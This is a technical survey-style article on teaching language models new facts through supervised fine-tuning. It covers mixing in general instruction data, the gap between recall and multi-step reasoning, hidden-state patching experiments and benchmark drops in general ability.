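# Mixing general instruction data with new facts in fine-tuning: effects on recall, multi-step reasoning and general ability

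## Teaching a model new facts by fine-tuning, and why general instructions are mixed in

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a fairly small set of examples chosen for some purpose. Companies and researchers use it to change how a model writes, to fit it to a task and, less reliably, to teach it facts missing from its original training text, such as a new product line, last month's events or the contents of an internal handbook. A model taught new facts this way typically learns quickly to repeat them when asked directly, but it often cannot combine them with anything else, and it gets worse at unrelated tasks. The usual remedy is to mix ordinary assistant tasks into the training set, which protects the model's performance on those unrelated tasks. It is much less clear whether mixing also helps the model reason with the new facts.

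### From pretraining to supervised fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the correct token slightly more probable. The resulting base model continues text, whether or not the continuation is what the writer wanted. For example, given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model on requests paired with suitable responses. The model learns the tasks in the training set and also gets better at following instructions in general (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech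 and Language Processing*).

Supervised fine-tuning is any further training on prompts paired with answers. Textbooks often use "instruction tuning" as a synonym, but it helps to keep the terms apart because such pairs can teach anything, including new facts. The initial model is the model before the fine-tuning in question. It has usually already gone through instruction tuning, so it has assistant skills that it could lose.

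Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same kind of quantity as pretraining, the cross-entropy loss. In the form that Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, use for teaching facts, written out over $N$ examples, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Example $i$ consists of a prompt $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$ of $|y_i|$ tokens; $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer, and $y_{i,<t}$ is the part before it. The term $p_\theta(\dots)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct token, given the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign makes the loss positive or zero, and the loss falls towards zero as the model becomes sure of the right tokens.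 A token contributes 4.6 to the inner sum if the model assigns it probability 0.01, 0.69 at probability 0.5, and 0.01 at probability 0.99.

The sum runs over answer tokens only (the prompt tokens are "masked"), so the model learns to produce answers and not to predict questions. Dividing by $|y_i|$ weights every example equally. Much training software instead averages over all answer tokens, which gives long answers more weight. The difference is large when facts are mixed with general tasks. In the data of Shi and colleagues, an answer stating a fact averages about 30 tokens and an answer to a general instruction about 340, so a mixture with equal numbers of each has roughly 11 times as many answer tokens from general instructions as from facts.

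The formula also does not include questions outside the training set. Once the model gives the trained answers with near certainty, the loss is almost zero, so the weights barely change. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) observed this for individual facts in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. When a model had memorised a fact but could not yet reason with it, the remaining loss was sometimes too small to drive further learning.

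Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices whose scaled product is added to a large weight matrix. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix and the common setting of rank 16, LoRA trains 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million. It tends to learn less and forget less than full fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues found that, averaged over three small models and two subject areas, LoRA gained 5 points on questions about the new facts, compared with 15 for full fine-tuning, and lost about half as much general ability.

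Continued pretraining trains on plain documents instead of prompt-response pairs, so every token counts towards the loss. It teaches facts poorly from small collections of text, even though the model first acquired its knowledge through pretraining. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for 40 passes on the full text of 259 Wikipedia articles about events of 2024. The model then answered 11% of exam-style questions on the articles correctly. Across nearly 4,000 further runs, question-answer pairs were among the most effective training formats and encyclopedia-style articles among the least.

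Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning*, taught GPT-4 facts about recent sporting events and compared two ways of adding training questions. Adding questions to increase the total number of tokens could raise accuracy but leave some facts with few questions, while adding them fact by fact covered the facts evenly.

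### An example to work with

Suppose Odile Brandt is the chief executive of an invented company, Pellworth Pumps, and was born in Turku. The initial model knows neither fact. A team writes a training question for each, mixes in examples of ordinary assistant tasks, and holds back other questions for testing.

| Purpose | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training: new-knowledge example | Who is the chief executive of Pellworth Pumps? | Odile Brandt. |
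| Training: new-knowledge example | What is Odile Brandt's birthplace? | Turku, in Finland. |
| Training: general instruction example | A train departs at 14:50 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. When does it arrive? Show your steps. | Two hours after 14:50 is 16:50. Another 35 minutes makes 17:25. The train arrives at 17:25. |
| Test: recall | Who runs Pellworth Pumps? | Odile Brandt. |
| Test: multi-step use | What is the birthplace of the person who runs Pellworth Pumps? | Turku. |

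A new-knowledge example states a fact that the model did not know before fine-tuning. A general instruction example shows ordinary assistant work, such as following instructions, mathematics or code, and contains none of the new facts. Recall means answering a direct question about a single new fact, preferably in wording that the training set did not use. Multi-step use means answering a question that requires combining a new fact with another fact or a calculation.

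Real training sets have the same form but are much larger. Shi and colleagues used 9,600 question-answer pairs in each subject area. Dai and colleagues trained models on facts from a biomedical database, including that IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. They held back the question that combines the two facts, which asks what drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo. Before training, they checked that the models could answer at most about 6% of the single-fact questions, because questions a model could already answer wouldn't show whether training had taught it anything.

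The knowing-using gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on recalling facts and its accuracy on multi-step questions that use the same facts. The name comes from Dai and colleagues, whose six models recalled at least 97% of the facts but answered at most 18% of the chained questions. A model that scores low on the Turku question may have the two facts but fail to combine them, or it may be unable to do this sort of reasoning at all. The fact-in-context test separates these cases by putting both facts into the prompt and asking the same question again, so that the model doesn't need to recall them. Papers often call this the oracle setting.

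### Why not just put the documents in the prompt?

If models reason well over facts in the prompt, an alternative to fine-tuning is to supply the facts there and leave the weights unchanged. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the question. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with continued pretraining and found that retrieval worked much better. *ImplicitHop* (2026) gives evidence that the prompt is also the better place for facts a model must combine. It tested three large models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names, the models got at least 94% of questions right for chains of up to three facts. From memory, they got 37–64% right on chains of two, although they already knew every fact involved.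 Difficulty combining remembered facts is therefore not limited to facts learned by fine-tuning.

A team might still choose to fine-tune. Retrieval has to find every passage that a multi-step question needs, and a typical pipeline that supplies four passages of 1,000 tokens adds about 4,000 tokens to each question. Some products have no document store to search, or run on devices where long prompts are slow. Zhao and colleagues say fine-tuning is sometimes the only practical way for a customer to get proprietary information into a large model. Fine-tuning can also work, at least for recall. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote facts into the weights of compressed models and tested them on questions about obscure subjects. Without retrieval, the updated models correctly answered 78–88% of the questions that the released versions had got wrong.

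The most direct recent comparison of fine-tuning and retrieval on multi-step questions seems to favour fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) built more than 10,000 four-option questions from Wikipedia's accounts of events in 2024. They tested three open models of about 7 billion weights, all trained on data from before those events. Guessing would score 25%. The unmodified models scored 28–33%, compared with 32–39% after continued pretraining, 65–75% with retrieval and 81–88% after supervised fine-tuning.

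The ranking of the last two depends heavily on what the fine-tuned models trained on. Yang and colleagues cut the event descriptions into 200-token passages and had two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, each write two multi-step questions per passage. They trained on DeepSeek's questions and tested on GPT-4's, so the passage behind a test question had normally supplied multi-step training questions too. For Pellworth Pumps, this would be like training on "Where does the head of Pellworth Pumps come from?" and then testing on the birthplace question. The fine-tuned models also had a component trained to pick one of the four options, which the retrieval models lacked. Yang and colleagues warn that supervised fine-tuning can mix up learning facts with learning the pattern of a task.

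The 81–88% result is good evidence that a team can train a model to answer a known kind of question about a known set of events, and that this can beat retrieval with small models. We can infer little from it about whether a model that has learned two facts separately will combine them.

### What the general examples are for

A team that teaches a model facts by fine-tuning wants it to learn them, reason with them, and keep its general ability (its performance on tasks unrelated to the new facts). These aims conflict because more passes over short factual answers strengthen recall but change weights that every other task relies on. A model trained on one-line answers also starts to give them everywhere. In the *InstructReplay* experiments, one model asked for a letter to a friend wrote a single eight-word sentence. Gentler training, such as with LoRA, does less damage but teaches less. Even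 firm recall doesn't ensure that the model can reason with the facts, a problem called the knowing-using gap.

The first reason for adding general instruction examples is to stop the damage. Loss of earlier knowledge or skills through training on new data is called catastrophic forgetting, and replay, training on old or general data alongside the new, is the standard defence. In terms of the loss, the team minimises a sum:

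$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{general}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new-knowledge examples, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{general}}$ is the loss on the general ones, and $\lambda$ is the loss weight, which multiplies the general loss. If an update makes the model worse at the train problem, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{general}}$ goes up, and the next updates counteract the change. The mixing ratio is the amount of general data relative to new-knowledge data. It can be measured in examples, tokens or loss weight, so a reported ratio needs a unit. The evidence for this use of general data is strong. With their form of replay, Shi and colleagues removed more than nine tenths of the average decline in general ability, and the models learned the new facts about as well as before.

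The other reason is to keep, or even improve, the model's ability to apply the new facts. To answer the Turku question, a model needs to know that Odile Brandt heads Pellworth Pumps and that Brandt was born in Turku. It also needs the habit of working through an intermediate step, which the train problem exercises. Training on bare answers may weaken that habit, so that the model guesses where the initial model would have worked the answer out. It is reasonable to expect general examples to prevent this.

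There are reasons to doubt that general examples do much more. The train problem contains nothing about Brandt or Turku, so it cannot teach the model to connect them. Dai and colleagues attribute the failure to where in the network the new fact is stored, and general examples may well not change that. Zhao and colleagues found that models struggled to use new facts in multi-step reasoning even when their training included similar reasoning examples. If practice with the new facts was not enough, general examples without them seem less likely to help.

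Experiments have hardly tested how mixing in general instruction data affects a model's ability to use new facts in multi-step reasoning. Shi and colleagues tested models on direct questions about the new facts and on general benchmarks. *From Amateur to Master* (2025) varied the share of replayed general data in continued pretraining and scored models on the subjects being taught and on other subjects, but did not score multi-step use of particular new facts. Dai and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues do measure multi-step use, but they vary other things, such as the model, the training format and the number of facts. Settling the question would take an experiment that holds the new facts fixed, changes only the amount of general instruction data, and asks two-step questions about those facts, and nobody appears to have published one.

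## Testing whether the model can reason with a new fact or only repeat it

An experiment on mixing general instruction data with new facts needs a test that a model cannot pass by repeating what it memorised. Such tests are easy to design badly, because the model may have been able to answer the question before training, or may need only one of the two facts that the question is meant to combine.

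### Building the test

The first step is to find out what the model knows before fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues asked each of their six models 1,000 of the training questions in each subject area before any fine-tuning. The larger models knew no more of the facts than the smaller ones, which is some evidence that the facts are obscure. A single answer can miss a fact that a model gives only some of the time. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, therefore collected ten answers to every question and counted a fact as known if the correct answer was the most frequent one. Their models were nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a given fact, so one query is probably enough for most facts. Using invented facts avoids the need to check what the model already knows.

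Two-step questions also need checking, because a model can reach the answer by association. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (a separate paper from *InstructReplay*), changed the person or thing a question started from so that the correct answer changed too. The initial model still gave the old answer 7.9% of the time.

Multi-step questions about the test facts must stay out of training, but training can include multi-step questions about other facts so that the model practises this type of question. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs they trained models on both facts and on the two-step question (where was Russ's spouse born?). For the other 243 they trained on the facts alone and kept the two-step questions for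 the test.

The two facts should also be in separate training examples. When Balesni and colleagues put both facts in the same document, Llama 3 8B began to answer some two-step questions directly. They suspect that such training links the first entity straight to the final answer. A training sentence like "Pellworth Pumps is run by Odile Brandt, who was born in Turku" would make the Turku question an unreliable test of reasoning.

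Dai and colleagues used two types of multi-step question, chaining and intersection. In a chaining question, the answer to one fact is the subject of the next. An example is "What is the birthplace of the person who runs Pellworth Pumps?" Its bridge entity is Odile Brandt, whom the question never names. An intersection question asks what two entities share. Suppose the team also teaches the model that Mikko Aho, Pellworth's head of finance, was born in Turku, and then asks in which city Brandt and Aho were both born. A model that remembers either birthplace can answer by repeating it. One of Dai and colleagues' intersection questions asks which protein carries both acitretin and propiolactone, and the answer, ALB, is also the trained answer for each drug separately. Their training set for that question includes a distractor, a side effect of acitretin, but a model can still score well without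 comparing anything.

Chaining questions can have the same weakness, depending on which link is new. Feng and colleagues count a fact as used in reasoning only if it serves as a premise, and treat a question whose final answer is the new fact as a test of recall. In Shi's experiments, fine-tuned models got 81–89% of two-step questions right when the new fact was the last link, so that the answer was the phrase they had trained on. They got about 30% right when the new fact came first and the answer was something they already knew about the entity linking the two steps. In the test set for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the new fact came last in 241 of 300 questions, so an average over all of them greatly overstates the model's ability to reason with new facts.

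Results also depend on whether one or both facts are new. In experiments by Balesni and colleagues, models that had learned both facts by fine-tuning did no better than chance on two-step questions. When only the first fact was invented and the second was common knowledge, Llama 3 8B correctly answered about 20% of two-step questions, compared with about 65% of questions that asked for the second fact alone. The Turku question relies on two new facts, while "Which river runs through Odile Brandt's birthplace?" relies on one, since the model has probably already learned that the Aura runs through Turku. Results for the two kinds of question should be reported separately.

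All these figures are for direct answers, with no written reasoning. The models that scored at chance on Balesni and colleagues' two-step questions did well when they could write out the steps, because a model that has written "Russ is married to Hay" only has to recall one more fact. A model that scores low on direct answers may therefore still be able to use the facts if it can write before it answers.

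### How large the gap is

*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave an early sign that a model can repeat new facts without being able to reason with them. The researchers invented 25 people with random names and trained commercial models from OpenAI and Google on 150 questions about attributes such as their weight, height and occupation. Then they asked questions that compare two people, such as whether Labigih is heavier than Faqapi. GPT-4o mini answered all the training questions correctly and 89% of reworded versions, but its accuracy on the comparisons fell from 37% before training to 30% after. Guessing yes or no would score about 50%. A poor score on comparisons is weak evidence about the other models' reasoning, because GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 99% of the training questions but only 35% of the reworded ones, and the two Gemini models barely learned the training questions.

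Dai and colleagues studied the gap much more systematically. They took their facts from a biomedical part and an academic part of STaRK, a public knowledge base, with about 50,000 relations in each. They treated a fact as a triplet of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as "the protein MRE11 interacts with ATRX". To build a chaining question, they chose a pattern by hand (a part of the body, a gene expressed there, a drug that targets the gene) and sampled facts that fitted it. A language model or a template then turned the facts into questions.

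Their main experiments taught 1,000 facts at once to each of six open models with between 1 and 8 billion weights. Training used LoRA for 50 epochs, meaning 50 passes over the data. The chaining test had 500 questions and the intersection test about 180, and an answer counted only if it matched an accepted answer exactly. They define the accuracy gap at the end of training, $T_{\max}$, as

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{mem}}(T_{\max}) - A_{\text{gen}}(T_{\max})$$

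where $A_{\text{mem}}$ is accuracy on the single-fact questions and $A_{\text{gen}}$ is accuracy on the multi-step ones. They also define a time lag, because multi-step use sometimes arrives later than recall:

$$T_{\text{gen}} = \min\{\,t : A_{\text{gen}}(t') = 1 \ \text{for all}\ t' \in [t,\, t+w]\,\}, \qquad \Delta T = T_{\text{gen}} - T_{\text{mem}}$$

$T_{\text{mem}}$ is the first epoch at which the model recalls all the facts. $T_{\text{gen}}$ is the epoch from which it keeps answering the multi-step question correctly. Setting $w$ to require ten correct epochs in a row keeps a lucky answer from counting.

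The table gives the accuracy of the six models. The "copied state" columns are from an experiment, described later, on the cause of the gap.

| Model | Biomedical: recall | Intersection | Chaining | Chaining, copied state | Academic: chaining | Chaining, copied state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.998 | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.440 | 0.046 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.997 | 0.798 | 0.114 | 0.542 | 0.052 | 0.288 |
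| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.996 | 0.774 | 0.124 | 0.504 | 0.068 | 0.310 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.102 | 0.316 | 0.082 | 0.182 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.993 | 0.815 | 0.126 | 0.404 | 0.064 | 0.240 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.986 | 0.795 | 0.182 | 0.458 | 0.072 | 0.222 |

Qwen2.5-3B recalls 99.7% of the biomedical facts but correctly answers only 11.4% of the chaining questions, which require combining two of them. If chaining were just two independent recalls, accuracy would be about 99.4% (0.997 × 0.997). The independence assumption hardly matters, because even if no question lacked more than one fact, missing facts could spoil only about 0.6% of the questions. On about 88% of the questions, then, the model fails although it can state both facts when asked for them separately.

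I would guess that the 88-point gap comes partly from a failure to combine facts and partly from rigid recall. Recall in this experiment means answering the training questions themselves, and a model that can produce a fact only in response to the exact sentence it trained on will fail any chain that needs that fact. Solving $r^2 = 0.114$ gives $r \approx 0.34$, so a model that recalled each fact in a third of new contexts would score as low as Qwen2.5-3B did. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered reworded questions at about that rate in *FineTuneBench*. Rigid recall can't explain the whole gap, though, because Balesni and colleagues trained on 30 wordings of each fact, and their models could use the facts in written reasoning but still gave direct answers at chance. Testing recall in fresh wording would show how much each cause contributes.

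The 0.994 figure also assumes a perfect reasoner, but language models are poor at answering two-step questions directly, even with facts from pretraining. Shi's three initial models got 51–54% on chains made from their own knowledge. In the pretraining runs of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest models, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50% on a simple two-step question about birth years. They lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of background text accompanied the question. About 0.5 is therefore a fairer reference for small models that must answer at once, which leaves a shortfall of about 40 points associated with learning the facts by fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the questions differ.

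It helps to measure reasoning with new facts question by question. Press and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2023, called the compositionality gap. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes it as failure on a two-step question despite success on the single facts behind it. The measure leaves out questions that the model fails because it lacks a fact, which a difference between two averages does not.

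More data or a larger model did not close the gap in Dai and colleagues' experiments. They varied the number of facts from 10 to 10,000, and chaining accuracy stayed between 0.08 and 0.18 whenever there were at least 100. Longer training helped in some cases. To measure the lag between recall and chaining, they trained a fresh copy of the model for 30 epochs on the facts behind a single question, and repeated this for 100 questions of each type. With LoRA, Qwen2.5-3B needed 10.9 epochs on average to recall the facts and 16.9 to chain them, a lag of 6 epochs. They calculated the lag only from runs in which the model eventually chained the facts, and at the end of training it answered only 32% of the chaining questions correctly. Full fine-tuning raised that to 61%, with a lag of about 2 epochs. The two Llama models stayed at about 30% with either method.

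Prompting Qwen2.5-3B to write two reasoning steps before answering raised its chaining accuracy from 0.114 to 0.288, and the 7B version reached 0.390. The same prompt roughly halved accuracy on intersection questions, though some of that drop may come from the scoring, which marked answers wrong if they lacked the label "Answer:". The gain on chaining is much smaller than the one Balesni and colleagues found, perhaps because Dai and colleagues taught each fact in fewer wordings.

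### New facts inside a chain of written reasoning

Zhao and colleagues tested a much larger model than any of the six above and found that letting it write out its reasoning often doesn't solve the problem, so the difficulty isn't only with answering immediately.

They tested the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 1.5 on 20, 200 or 4,000 facts. The facts concerned real people, animals and companies with short Wikipedia entries, invented counterparts of these, and personas for the model to adopt. Each training set presented its facts in one of five formats: direct questions and answers, longer conversations, role-play, encyclopedia-style articles, or worked reasoning problems. They used about 10,000 characters of training text per fact, whatever the format, to keep the comparison fair. They then ran six types of test on each of the nearly 700 fine-tuned models, for a total of roughly 4,000 experiments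 by the paper's count.

The reasoning problems require the model to use a new fact without asking for it directly. In one training example, a user asks how many members of the Australian parliament a diplomat might aim to meet in a four-year term. The answer works through the size of parliament, then brings in the invented fact that a High Commissioner named Brenton Browder met 107 of them. A typical test question is simpler. For example, a model that has learned that a park ranger knows 750 miles of trails might have to calculate half that distance. This takes one new fact and one calculation, and the answer can be any length.

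The models did relatively badly on these reasoning tests after every training format. Training on worked reasoning problems gave the best results but made the models worse at answering direct questions about the same facts. Question-and-answer training did poorly on reasoning, though it was near the top on all the other tests. Zhao and colleagues kept only questions that a model could answer with the facts in its prompt, so the questions themselves were not the difficulty. But they acknowledge that the prompt also hints at which facts are relevant, which the fine-tuned model has to work out alone.

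That last step may explain why written reasoning helped so much in Balesni and colleagues' experiments and less here. The model can tell from the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" which facts to look up, but a question about a diplomat's meetings doesn't mention Brenton Browder. Zhao and colleagues suspect two known limitations of language models are responsible. These are the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" can't answer questions about B with A, and difficulty in reaching a fact in the middle of memorised text. Their experiments don't test either explanation.

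Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the training data grew in proportion. By contrast, Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to write in a given tone well enough that another model matched its replies to the correct one of ten tones 96.3% of the time. A team that judges fine-tuning by how quickly a model picks up a style will greatly overestimate how well it teaches facts.

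### Where a memorised fact gets stuck

Dai and colleagues offer an explanation of the gap that they could test inside the network. A language model processes text through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen2.5-3B), and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. Dai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning stores a new fact in hidden states that are good enough for recall, often in early or very late layers, while multi-step reasoning happens in the middle layers.

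They tested this by copying hidden states, a method they call self-patching. Take the question of which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo:

1. Run the question through the fine-tuned model and save the hidden state of the word "embryo" after every layer.
2. Run the same question again. At some target layer, overwrite the state of "embryo" with the one saved from a different source layer, and let the remaining layers finish the computation.
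3. Check whether the answer is now right, and repeat for every pair of source and target layers.

For example, copying the hidden state for "embryo" from layer 27 into layer 18 lets the middle layers work on the word after the later layers have processed it. If the later layers attach the gene IGFBP3 to the word, the middle layers can use the gene to look up the drug. In an ordinary run, they can't do this because the information appears only after they have run. The copy adds nothing from outside the model, so a right answer means the necessary information was already somewhere in its hidden states.

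Copying raised the chaining accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on biomedical facts from 0.114 to 0.542, and the gain was large for all six models in both subject areas. For up to 43 in 100 biomedical questions, Qwen2.5-3B had the information and could combine it, but failed because the information was in the wrong place. The experiment doesn't explain why it failed on the 46 in 100 that no copy fixed.

The 0.542 is an upper bound, since a question counts as recovered if any of the 1,296 pairs of layers gives the right answer, and with so many attempts some successes could be luck. As a control, Dai and colleagues copied in the state from an unrelated question, which gave 0.184. But they copied only between matching layers, so the control had far fewer chances to succeed. Comparing positions is more reassuring. In about 500 runs where Qwen2.5-7B had memorised the facts but never learned to chain them,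 copying the state of the entity recovered 64% of the answers, while copying at a random word recovered 14%. Copying the state from the single-fact training question, instead of from the chaining question, worked for much the same pairs of layers, which suggests that the copied state contains the learned fact.

Repeating the whole scan at each epoch showed how the fact spreads. When the model first memorises a fact, copying between certain layers already produces the right answer to the chaining question, but the model can't yet answer it without copying. In runs that eventually succeed, copying works between more and more pairs of layers as training goes on, until the model no longer needs it. In the other runs, the number of working pairs stops growing before the model reaches that point.

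Learning may plausibly stop because the loss on a memorised fact is near zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct token's logit has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. It falls from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.001 at $p = 0.999$, a 500-fold drop. The loss also does not depend on which layers store the fact.

So Dai and colleagues added a term that does depend on it. Layer-wise representation self-distillation pulls the hidden state in a middle layer towards the one in a late layer:

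$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\frac{\left\lVert h_i^{\text{mid}} - \mathrm{sg}\!\left(h_i^{\text{late}}\right)\right\rVert^2}{\left\lVert h_i^{\text{late}}\right\rVert^2}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

$T$ is the set of tokens that name the head entity ("embryo" in the example), and $h_i^{\text{mid}}$ and $h_i^{\text{late}}$ are the hidden states of token $i$ halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers. The stop-gradient $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the late state as fixed, so training moves the middle state towards it. The weight $\mu$ sets the strength of this pull, and $\lambda$ is still the loss weight on general data. This term does not shrink just because the model is sure of the answer.

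With $\mu = 1$, chaining accuracy on Qwen2.5-3B rose from 0.096 to 0.187, averaged over three runs and the last 20 epochs, while recall fell from 0.995 to 0.978. Chaining accuracy also nearly doubled on the 1.5B version and rose by about a fifth on the two Llama models. The gain appeared in all twelve paired comparisons and kept growing after accuracy under plain fine-tuning had levelled off, which fits the idea that training had stalled. The gain is still small, since the new objective recovered 9 points on a model where copying had recovered 43.

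Shi retested the method in November 2026 and found that it did harm. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.23 on two-step questions after training with the method, compared with 0.30 after plain fine-tuning. It also kept only 55% of the unrelated facts it had known, compared with 83% after plain fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B kept only 7% with the method. Shi replaced facts the model already believed, one at a time, while Dai and colleagues added 1,000 facts it had never known. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) treats adding and overwriting as distinct capabilities with separate benchmarks, so both results may be right. Still, the loss of unrelated facts is a serious concern for anyone who wants to preserve general ability, and Dai and colleagues checked only recall of the new facts.

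Shi also disagrees about the cause. He argues that fine-tuning trains the model to output a new answer while its middle layers still represent the old one. If a woman has become a citizen of Japan, the fine-tuned model answers "Japan" when asked for her citizenship, but the layers that carry out the second reasoning step still receive a representation of her old country for the phrase "the country she is a citizen of". Shi compared hidden states at the layer where that step finishes using the phrase. The state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before training and in only 38% after ordinary fine-tuning. When he replaced it with the initial model's state for the new entity, accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B rose from between 0.21 and 0.28, depending on the training method, to about 0.55.

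The two accounts differ over whether a usable version of the fact already exists elsewhere in the network. In both, the model can still take the second step if the right state reaches the middle layers. Shi's evidence is cleaner on this point because he chose the state in advance instead of searching for one that worked, but it covers only bridge entities the model already knew well, which excludes Odile Brandt.

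### What this would mean for mixing

Dai and colleagues trained only on questions about single facts, and Zhao and colleagues trained only on examples about their chosen entities and personas. Neither group included general instruction examples, so any conclusions about mixing drawn from these studies are inferences.

If either account of the cause is right, general examples should do little for direct answers. After fifty epochs of training only on facts, Qwen2.5-3B could still combine them on some of the chaining questions it had failed, once the information was in the right place. The copying experiment gives only an upper bound on how many. On those questions, there was no damage for general data to prevent. General examples do keep the total loss from vanishing, so the weights keep changing after the model has memorised the facts, but nothing directs those changes at the new facts. A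 control run by Dai and colleagues also suggests that general examples would help little. When they applied the alignment term to the words just before the entity instead of to the entity itself, chaining accuracy was 0.101, against 0.102 with no alignment. If training on neighbouring words in the same question doesn't help, examples that never mention the entity seem unlikely to do better.

Mixing might still help in two indirect ways. First, it could make full fine-tuning more practical. Full fine-tuning gave the Qwen models much better chaining than LoRA did when they learned a few facts at a time, and its main drawback is damage to general ability, which replay largely prevents. Second, mixing might help with written reasoning, where neither account of hidden states applies directly. If general examples do keep the model working through steps, they would also preserve the advantage that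 Balesni and colleagues found for models that reason in writing.

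## Choosing the general examples

General examples protect only the abilities they exercise, so choosing them starts with finding out which abilities training on facts damages. Shi and colleagues measured this in November 2026 in their work on *InstructReplay*. They trained three small assistant models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on facts from engineering documents and, in separate runs, on facts from biomedical articles published between May and August 2026. Each of the six runs made one pass over 9,600 question-answer pairs, covering about 3,600 facts with two or three questions each. They compared each trained model with its initial model on five public benchmarks.

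### The damage appears in written answers

The table gives averages over the six runs, which contained no general examples.

| Benchmark | Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Median answer length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow checkable instructions, such as writing only in lowercase | −44.9 | 190 → 20 |
| MATH-500 | Solve competition mathematics problems | −28.0 | 242 → 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Solve varied reasoning tasks | −36.0 | 122 → 54 |
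| HumanEval+ | Write short Python functions | −30.5 | 46 → 23 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | −0.4 | none written |

Accuracy on the four benchmarks that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average, while MMLU accuracy hardly changed, probably because of how MMLU was scored. Shi and colleagues counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the model didn't have to write anything. A model that has stopped writing out solutions can still pass such a test, so a team that checks its fine-tuned model only on MMLU may miss the damage.

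Some of the loss is due to format. On BIG-Bench Hard, the scoring program could extract no result from 45% of answers after training, up from 6% before. But accuracy also fell among the answers it could read, from 76% to 64%. On IFEval, the short answers lost much less accuracy on length requirements (11 points) than on requirements for a format, such as sections or lists (55 points), or for specific opening or closing phrases (77 points).

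Shi and colleagues trained 60 models with various methods, and the models whose answers shrank most usually lost the most accuracy (the rank correlation was 0.77 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark). Answers that grew longer also failed more often. Among IFEval questions that the initial model got right, the trained models failed on 20% when their answer was within 25% of the original length, 70% when it was less than 25% as long, and 49% when it was more than 25% longer. Shorter answers therefore seem to be the most common symptom of a wider drift away from how the initial model answers.

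### Why this probably harms multi-step use

Shi and colleagues did not ask multi-step questions, so the claim that training on facts alone harms multi-step reasoning in the same way is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Balesni and colleagues found that models that learn two facts by fine-tuning usually have to write down the intermediate step to combine them. A model that has learned to answer everything in a few words will skip that step and guess. A different network design is unlikely to remove the need for it, since none of the alternatives tried in *Physics of Language Models* made direct two-step answers reliable.

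Balesni and colleagues also trained their models on worked two-step answers about other facts while the models learned the new ones. A training set of bare facts contains no such examples. Even so, models may not completely lose the habit of reasoning in steps, since asking for written steps still helped Dai and colleagues' Qwen models with chaining questions after 50 epochs of short answers.

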